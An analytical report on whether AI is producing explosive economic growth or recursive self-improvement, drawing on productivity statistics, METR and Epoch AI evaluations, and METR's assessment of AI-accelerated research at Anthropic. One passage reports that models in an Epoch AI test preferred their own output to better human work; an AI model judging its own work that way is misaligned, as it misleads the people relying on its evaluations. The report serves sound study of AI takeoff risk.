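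### The tests in 2026

American productivity growth has recovered from its slowdown, but only to its long-run average. Output per hour grew by 1.5% a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. It has grown by 2.2% a year since then, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The average since 1947 is 2.1%, according to *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Growth did not rise during 2026. The rate over the previous four quarters was 2.8% in the first quarter, as Quartz (2026) reported, 2.2% in the second, as BLS published it at the time, and 2.1% in the third, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

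Productivity growth in a single quarter is a poor guide because statisticians keep revising the estimates. BLS (2026) raised its estimate for the third quarter of 2025 to an annual rate of 5.2% and first estimated the fourth at 2.8%, but by June 2026 the fourth-quarter figure was 1.6%. The 5.2% was partly the result of a recount in which BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the spring of 2024 without changing its estimates of output.

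Capital's share of income has moved further in the direction the model requires. Workers received 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, down from more than 60% in 2000 and the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Capital's share has therefore risen from a little under 40% to 47%. If it kept rising by the same percentage each year, it would reach 100% in about a century, which is roughly the date Nordhaus gave.

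The simplified model gives an even later date. With capital at 47% of income, it produces growth of 2.1% a year only if capital improves by about 2.4% a year, and at that pace θ takes about 160 years to reach 100%.

A falling labour share can also have causes other than machines replacing people. Companies may have gained more power to set prices. Statisticians also began to count software and research as investment, which adds to measured capital income. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, found that this change could account for the whole long-run decline in their American data. The accounting change can't explain a jump within a single year, such as the 17.8% rise in nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output that BLS reports for the year to mid-2026.

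The price test is the hardest to update, because nobody knows exactly how much software prices fall. In November 2026 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American national accounts, raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Prokerala's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because the bureau had new price data. When the estimated price falls, the same spending counts as more software.

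Investment in computing has changed most since Nordhaus wrote. In the first estimate for the third quarter, spending grew at an annual rate of 37.4% on information processing equipment, 9.6% on software and 7.5% on research and development, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) gives a revised figure of 21.8% for all equipment. Business investment had by then grown at double-digit rates for three straight quarters.

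Nordhaus's estimate of about a century is very sensitive to the growth rate of information capital. Suppose information capital is a tenth of the capital stock and everything else grows by 2% a year. If information capital grows by 4% a year, it takes 113 years to become half of the stock. If it grows by 15% a year, it takes 18 years. The boom could therefore bring this one date forward by most of a century, but only if it lasted for nearly two decades.

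The total stock of capital responds much more slowly. If firms invest 14% of output each year and own capital worth one and a half years of output, raising investment by 12% adds only about one percentage point to the stock's annual growth. That might be enough to end the stock's slow decline relative to output that Nordhaus found, but it is far from the rapid rise his model requires.

Wages still fail the test. After adjusting for consumer prices, hourly pay rose by 1.0% in the year to the third quarter and fell by 0.1% in the year to the second. Nordhaus adjusted wages for the prices of what firms produce, so these figures are not quite the same as his. But pay measured his way equals productivity multiplied by labour's share, so it grows more slowly than productivity whenever that share falls. In his model wages also lag behind productivity, but their growth speeds up every decade. The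 American pattern of ordinary productivity growth, a shrinking labour share and weak pay looks more like a transfer of income from workers to owners than the start of runaway growth.

### How much is a building boom

National accounts count a data centre as output when it is built, before anyone uses it. Growth can therefore rise because firms are buying machines, whether or not the machines turn out to be useful. Imports reduce this effect. If a company spends $100 million on servers and $70 million of that goes on parts from abroad, investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $70 million, so domestic output rises by only $30 million.

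Economists disagreed widely about how much AI added to US growth in 2025 because they treated imported equipment differently. Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year* reports the Goldman Sachs view given in its title, along with a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who attributed 92% of growth in the first half of the year to information processing equipment and software. Furman counted the spending, while Goldman Sachs subtracted the chips and other equipment imported from countries such as Taiwan and South Korea. In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, written at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Rubinton and Patro (2026) also find that AI has so far affected GDP through investment, and they treat its effect on productivity as an open debate.

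Economists at the Federal Reserve Board estimated that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to GDP growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, or about a third of the total, even after subtracting imports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that net imports of computers and their components alone reduced AI's contribution by 0.45 points.

The boom also reaches the rest of the economy. Consumer spending, which makes up more than two thirds of the economy, grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter and contributed nearly 3 percentage points to growth before accounting for imports. The Standard attributes most of that spending to richer households whose shares had gained in value. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts overall growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter. Output therefore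 grew by 1.1% in three months, compared with the 6.8% it would have grown at 30% a year, the rate economists call explosive.

An investment boom explains most of the change in computing and part of the change in overall growth. It doesn't explain all of the recovery in productivity, because the period of 2.2% average growth began at the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT. It also doesn't explain all of the fall in labour's share, which began even earlier. The United States had a similar boom from the mid-1990s, when firms bought computers and connected them to the internet. Productivity grew by almost 3% a year, faster than it has since 2019. Nordhaus's first test would have shown acceleration in 2000, but productivity growth slowed again after about a decade.

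### More researchers for the same progress

Nordhaus looked for signs of speed-up in the whole economy. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked at the process that is supposed to cause it. They divide growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

To count researchers consistently over time, they divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. If growth stays the same while this number rises, each researcher must be contributing less.

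Moore's law is their clearest case, and the source of the eighteenfold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year. They also found falling research productivity in medicine and in farming, where yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew steadily while research on them grew many times over. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had fallen by almost half, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5.1% a year.

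The β of the growth models equals the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology. It is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, for chips and about 5.1/1.6, or a little over 3, for the whole economy. Research productivity falls faster each year in chips than in the whole economy, but only because chips improve so fast. Davidson and colleagues took their figures for chips and general research from this work.

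The economy-wide figure is weaker evidence than the one for chips. It assumes that growth comes from formal research, although firms also improve by copying and reorganising. It also relies on official productivity estimates, which errors in price statistics can distort. Such errors can't affect crop yields and transistor counts, which are physical quantities. Finally, the economy-wide figure depends on measuring progress in percentages. Thomas Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that productivity has mostly risen by roughly constant amounts. If so, the percentage growth rate would fall even with steady progress, and ideas need not be getting harder to find.

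Both results describe research done by people, so they don't show what happens once machines can do it.

### Returns to research on AI software

For AI software, researchers usually report r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Since r equals 1/β, the efficiency of software that does all its own research grows at an ever-increasing rate if r is above 1.

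In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated the numerator of this ratio. They found that the computing power models needed to reach the same score had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. The denominator, the growth of research effort, is harder to measure. If effort doubled every year, r would be 12/8, or 1.5, and runaway growth would be possible, but the range of five to 14 months allows any r from 0.86 to 2.4. If effort doubled every eight months, the central estimate of r would be 1.

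Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) therefore compared several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. The chess program Stockfish has unusually good records, because volunteers test every proposed change on a shared network that logs the work. The paper estimated r at about 0.8 for Stockfish, which would mean that progress slows down even if the program did all its own research. For computer vision, the estimate was about 1.4. The uncertainty ranges of most of these estimates include 1, so Davidson and colleagues' choice of 1 for software is a reasonable middle value.

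These estimates share a weakness because AI companies increased their computing power along with their staff, and researchers used it to run experiments. If all the progress is attributed to people, r will be too high for a future in which the number of AI researchers grows very rapidly while the number of chips stays the same.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can replace missing computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, so they could estimate the elasticity of substitution from how much the companies shifted towards computing in response. If the relative price of computing halves and a company uses six times as much of it per researcher, the elasticity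 is about 2.6. If the company keeps the same mixture whatever the price, the elasticity is zero.

The baseline estimate of the elasticity was 2.58. The second version used the number of experiments a company could run at the size of the best current models. Companies had far more computing power per researcher than before, but each such experiment also needed far more of it, so the number of experiments per researcher had hardly responded to the price. The estimated elasticity in this version was about zero.

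Suppose a company spends equal amounts on researchers and computing, and AI gives it a thousand times as many researchers on the same chips. The company would get about 330 times as much research done if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is 2.58, but no more than before if it is zero.

Which estimate is right depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. If they usually can, the baseline is closer to the truth. The data cannot settle this, because they cover only four companies over at most eleven years, and much of the pay and computing data is incomplete. They also end before AI systems did much of the research.

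### Whether automation changed in kind

Even if growth hasn't changed, machines might have begun to take over different kinds of work. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson (2020) looked for such a change in 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of American job were between 1999 and 2019. They tried to predict the reports from pay, employment, two published scores of how vulnerable each job was to automation, and 251 job features from a government database.

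Pay, employment and the vulnerability scores together explained about 15% of the differences in automation between jobs. The 25 most predictive job features explained about 55%, and they were the ones one would expect from traditional automation, such as whether equipment sets the pace of the work. The same features predicted automation at the start and end of the period. Jobs had become more automated because they had acquired more of those features, and machines had not started to take over a new kind of job. Jobs that became more automated showed no particular change in pay or employment.

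This is good evidence against the claims of an automation revolution made in the 2010s. It is weak evidence about the present, because the data stop three years before ChatGPT. Rubinton and Patro report that by August 2025, 37% of American workers were using generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Repeating the study with current data would show whether office work has become easier to automate for new reasons, but the experts' reports lag behind changes in the jobs they describe.

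### What the statistics miss

Like the computers that More mentioned in 1998, electricity took decades to raise productivity. Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories gained most from electricity only in the 1920s, after their owners replaced the central steam engine and its belts with a motor on each machine and rearranged the buildings to suit. Firms that are reorganising around AI today may look less productive for a while, since they pay for the work now and get the results later. Nordhaus's tests would detect a technology like this only some time after it arrived, and a very fast takeoff might be over before the figures for it came out.

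National accounts can also miss the value of free goods. If someone used to pay a lawyer $200 for a simple contract and now gets one from a free chatbot, measured output falls by $200 even though the client still gets a contract. But it would take a great deal of free output to hide a large change. Chad Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, calculated that the slowdown after 2004 had reduced annual US output by at least $3 trillion. Published estimates of the free internet's value to its users were far lower. Free AI services could plausibly hide a percentage point of growth a year, but not growth of 30%.

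Averaging across sectors hides more than the omission of free goods does. Suppose that a sector making up 0.1% of the economy doubles its output every year at constant prices while the rest grows by 2%. The whole economy grows by 2.1% in the first year, which nobody would notice. After three years the rate is 2.7%, still within the normal range. After five years it is 4.8%, and after seven about 12%. National statistics would therefore give only a few years' warning of a change that had been under way in one industry for much longer.

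In practice, a sector that doubles its output every year usually has to cut its prices to sell it all, and statisticians weight each sector's growth by what people spend on it. If spending on the fast sector doesn't rise, its weight stays at 0.1%, and it adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, however long the doubling continues. That is an accurate measure of its contribution, because buyers elsewhere in the economy have found little use for the extra output. But the growth figures would look the same if the sector were making self-improving software that it had not yet sold.

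## Experiments and records from AI research itself

If self-improving software existed but had not yet been sold, it would be easiest to find inside the companies that make AI, and some of them have begun to let outsiders look. In Good's argument, each machine speeds up the making of the next, so the relevant measure at these companies is how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Trials with programmers

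Much of AI research is programming, and researchers have run randomised trials of programmers working with and without AI. The best-known trial, now mainly of historical interest, comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers did 246 tasks on those projects, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and early-2025 versions of Anthropic's Claude.

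In a trial, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the trial is decent evidence that AI slowed them down, but it doesn't measure the size of the slowdown precisely.

By contrast, an earlier trial at Google found that AI sped programmers up. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 engineers a complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, again with a wide margin of error. METR's programmers knew their own code thoroughly, so AI may have helped them less. Neither trial tested today's models. METR also found that programmers who had just done the work were wrong about whether AI had helped at all, and that finding is likely to hold for longer.

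METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers came from the first trial, and they now took 18% less time with AI. The 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR called the data an unreliable signal, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

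A few missing tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a programmer has nine jobs that each take ten hours by hand and 4% less time with AI, and one job that takes twenty hours by hand and two with AI. If the programmer submits only the first nine, the trial records a saving of 4%, although the saving over all ten is about 20%. METR concluded that its figures were probably a lower bound and that AI was speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but could not say by how much.

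One way around the problem is to give everybody the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model, or trains an existing model further. Each was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The task was real AI research work, and participants could not hold back the tasks that suited AI best. But the study was a pilot with a single task that a computer could score, and nobody worked without AI, so it measures only the gain from one model to the next.

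That step may matter less in ordinary work. On 12 June 2026 a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most of its users in Anthropic's coding tool went back to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), Yining Hua of Harvard found that the rate at which these developers got finished changes accepted into their projects barely changed. Adopting a coding agent had raised that rate far more than any model upgrade. The study is observational and covers a short period, but it suggests that something other than model quality was limiting the rate.

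### Time horizons

Models change faster than researchers can run trials, so METR also tests AI systems working alone. Its main measure is the time horizon, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent six times on each task, then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. An agent that nearly always finishes tasks that take a person ten minutes, finishes half of those that take two hours and hardly ever finishes those that take a week has a 50% time horizon of two hours.

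METR's time horizons are easy to misread. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for the tasks, and agents are usually several times faster at tasks they can do. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of about that length and always failed on another third. The human times come from people new to the problem, such as a freelancer on the first day. Someone who knew the project well would be quicker, so a two-hour task in METR's set is less than two hours of an expert's normal work.

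METR first estimated that time horizons double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's early 2026 update, put the recent pace at tenfold a year and included a forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were still growing tenfold a year, doubling about every 3.6 months. The old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so METR added longer ones. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. Another year at that pace would bring the horizon to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

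The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including tasks that nobody had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are and the growth in horizons would look slower.

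The doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6. Good's loop, in which machines improve their successors, would produce such an acceleration, but so would a better training method, which can raise the pace once. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on several measures at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Developers train these models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warned that the gain may be smaller where answers are hard to check.

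### Work that is hard to score

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks calling for judgement that Kinniment and colleagues also gave to models. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The failure at designing tests matters for Good's loop because a laboratory that can't tell whether a new model is better can't reliably improve it.

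Epoch AI ran a similar check on its own research and analysis about AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from that work and had people grade the results against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score almost the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious handicap for a machine that had to judge its own improvements.

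The test is small, and one organisation both set the standard and graded the work against it. It is still a useful corrective to the benchmark scores because it shows a 17-point gap that the index does not capture. Work graded at 82% can also save an employee a lot of time, so a model that falls short of the standard can still be useful for research.

The closest thing to a direct test of Good's loop is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers have cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, in 82 steps. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each further 1% improvement, mostly on ideas that failed. It then let six AI models work alone from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 each. The apparent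 gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which people could have achieved for roughly $2,500 and $3,750.

The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable but many were unoriginal. So by mid-2026 models were beginning to contribute to this kind of research on their own, though small gains cost about as much as they would from a person. Stronger models have come out since, but *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from the early results of another Epoch AI test, InnovationEval, that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

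### What Google and OpenAI report

AI companies have better data than outsiders, and Google DeepMind published some in October 2026. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was writing most of the company's production code, but the company found no significant speed-up in its progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of what its models can do had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment.

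Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account at the end of November, saying that self-improvement is driving the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Both accounts could be true. At least one of those models, Neon, came out after the October report. AI could also be doing much of the research while rising difficulty cancels the gain, as in the steady case of Hanson's self-improving engineer. Still, Kavukcuoglu was speaking to a newspaper about a race with OpenAI and Anthropic, and an index measured over a longer period is better evidence.

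OpenAI has released data on how its staff use AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam criticized the best-known forecasts and compared the OpenAI and Google records with projections from METR's chart. The projected time horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies saw in their own work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite end, which work inside a company often lacks.

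If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the factor of 33 between them would amount to a constant delay of 18 months. Naam's more damaging observation is that OpenAI's internal horizon, measured at 80% success, grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October, so the gap was widening. Four months is a short time to judge a trend, and OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

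### The last tasks

Simple arithmetic explains how AI can write most of a company's code without making its research much faster. Take a project that needs 100 days of work. If AI does 80% of it instantly, 20 days remain, and the project goes five times as fast. If AI does 95%, five days remain, and it goes 20 times as fast. More generally, if AI does a share p of the work at s times the old speed, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

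1 / (1 − p + p/s)

| Share of the work that AI does | AI 3 times as fast | AI 12 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 7.7 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 10.8 | 100 |
| 100% | 3 | 12 | No limit |

This is the strictest form of the weak-link rule that economists apply to the whole economy, used here for a single project. DeepMind's figures fit it well. If every code change took equal time and AI instantly completed the 12% that needed no human, those changes alone would speed up the work by only 14%, which would be hard to notice on an index. AI presumably also shortened many of the other changes, so the effect may be larger.

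Automating part of a job can also increase the work that remains. The Czech article *AI píše o třetinu víc kódu*, published by Centrum.cz, describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard of about 300 million work records from hundreds of software companies. After companies adopted AI agents, their staff produced about 30% more code, but the number of finished tasks did not change significantly. Reviewing a change took 49% longer on average. If a change used to take ten hours to write and five to review, it would now take about 7.7 hours to write and 7.5 to review, for a total of 15.2 hours instead of 15.

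Readers of a post by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa discussed a related case, prompted by Anthropic's figures on how much code it produces. If engineers spent half their time on things other than coding, and each piece of code still needed as much of that other work as before, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. A company whose code output rises by much more than that must be speeding up the other work too, or writing less valuable code. It might, for example, use the extra code to test many more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

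Automating the last tasks speeds up a project the most, because each one is a larger share of the work that remains. If AI does its part instantly, raising its share of a 100-day project from 95% to 99% saves only four days, but the project then takes one day instead of five. If AI started with half the work and took over another tenth every year, the speed-up would go from 2 times to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and then 10. A modest speed-up today is therefore weak evidence against a large one a few years later. It isn't evidence for one either, since the last tenth may be much harder to automate than the rest. Judging by what models find hard, that tenth would consist largely of choosing what to study and evaluating the results.

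### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The most detailed record of the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR staff work inside the company for eleven weeks, until the end of October 2026, where they saw test scores for unreleased models and held about fifteen interviews. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.

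That estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's overall judgement was a factor of about two, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The result also depends on models that outsiders can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi, who finds the report alarming, grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

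Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), in Spanish, lists further reservations from METR itself. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

METR was confident that the computing power used for training had not grown faster than before, and guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, the pace doubled but would have risen only 20% without AI, so AI made the research about 1.7 times as fast. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. Anthropic's computing power kept growing, so the record doesn't refute the objection that AI researchers would stall on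 a fixed number of chips.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains, estimating in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had said a few months earlier. By the formula above, a twelvefold gain on 55% of the work would double the speed of the whole, so the estimates of 12 and 2 are compatible. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and its own 2025 trial gives good reason to do so. METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) has since run its own survey, which asks about speed and value separately because a task done ten times as fast may have been hardly worth doing. METR still found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

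Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access depends on company policy, so critics question whether METR can act as a check.

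Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress, so it had a reason to report it. But it had also promised stricter security and monitoring by the time AI let it make two years of progress in one, which gave it a reason to report slightly less than that. In August it said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

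People still direct the research at Anthropic and use AI mostly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous AI contributions would soon play a larger role. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident in this finding.

Even if the factor of two is right, it describes a single increase in pace, and runaway growth would require the pace to keep rising. Anthropic's published record shows one such increase, in October 2025, followed by a year of data. Over one year, a steady doubled pace would look much like the start of runaway growth.

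## Data on how far leaders pull ahead

A company that speeds up its own research gets further ahead only if its rivals can't copy or match the results equally fast. In 1998, Sandberg raised the same issue for whole societies, asking whether technology builds on itself faster than it spreads. Economists now have two centuries of records on how inventions spread between countries, and several organisations measure how many months AI's followers are behind its leaders.

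### Arriving late and using little

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, traced 15 technologies through 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay varied widely, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

Shorter delays don't guarantee smaller income gaps, because the same delay leaves a country further behind when the leaders grow faster. A country 50 years behind leaders whose income grows by 2% a year has about the same relative income gap as a country 100 years behind leaders whose income grows by 1% a year.

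Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, distinguished two ways a country can be behind in technology. They plotted the use of 25 technologies over time in 139 countries and found curves of much the same shape, some shifted sideways and some downwards. A sideways shift shows how much later the technology arrived, which they call the adoption lag. A downward shift means people use less of the technology even long after it arrives, which they call low intensity of use. A country that gets telephones 30 years late may still end up with as many per person as the leaders, while one that gets them only ten years late but installs a quarter as many will stay behind.

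Over the two centuries, the gap in adoption lags between rich and poor countries narrowed, while the gap in intensity of use widened. Lags explain a significant part of the growth in the income gap during the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity explain its growth during the twentieth. In the working-paper version, Comin and Mestieri calculated that together they account for 80% of the divergence between rich and poor countries since 1820. That figure depends on how well their model separates technology's effect on income from income's effect on how much technology people can buy.

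The historical evidence on Sandberg's question is mixed. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that gaps between countries in their use of a typical technology shrank by 4% a year, a rate that would halve a gap in about 17 years. Convergence was three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. But the same countries tended to lead in technology after technology, and levels of use varied about five times as much between countries as incomes did.

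### First place among the laboratories

The closest race in AI is between the companies that build the strongest models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several test results into its Intelligence Index. The company in first place on the index changed repeatedly in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | First place | Best model from another company | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
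| Start of the year | OpenAI, 50 | Anthropic, 49 | 1 |
| February | Google, 57 | Anthropic, 53 | 4 |
| Summer | Anthropic, 61 | OpenAI, 59 | 2 |
| 1 September | Anthropic, 66 | OpenAI and xAI, 61 | 5 |

Anthropic also held first place briefly in February, before Google took it. The scores for the start of the year come from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, the February scores from its *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, and the summer scores from a later report there. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the September scores.

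First place passed between companies at least twice during the autumn. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook Anthropic's models on 28 October, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had regained the lead by 17 November, less than three weeks later. Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's newest model second in November.

The leads were also short in time. Fable 5.1 scored four points more than Fable 5, released twelve weeks earlier, so a five-point lead equaled three or four months of progress at that pace. If a laboratory's AI were speeding up its research so much that no one could catch up, that laboratory should hold first place for longer and longer, and none has done so yet. But the same few companies always exchange first place, so this group could still be pulling away from everyone else.

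Raschka, who keeps dated copies of the index, warns that Artificial Analysis revises both the tests and the results. In the summer The Decoder reported scores of 61 for Claude Opus 5, 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1 September Artificial Analysis listed the same three models at 63, 62 and 61, although the models had not improved. Only gaps between scores from the same day are comparable, and even those can change size when the tests change.

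### How many months behind

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. AI spreads fastest through these open-weight models, because a follower doesn't need the leader's permission or data centres. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about three months for January 2023 to October 2025, using the same comparison.

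Epoch AI's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up favors the open model. It resamples the test results many times, and if the open model beats an older leading model in at least 5% of the samples, it counts as having plausibly caught up. If the open model's actual score must be higher, the lag is six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so gaining 8 points would take about seven months.

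The gap looks larger on other tests. Epoch AI estimated that open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, and six to seven months behind in computer security. *How far behind are open models?* compares eight private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, with nine public ones. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. The private tests are the better guide because developers can train towards a public test, sometimes without meaning to.

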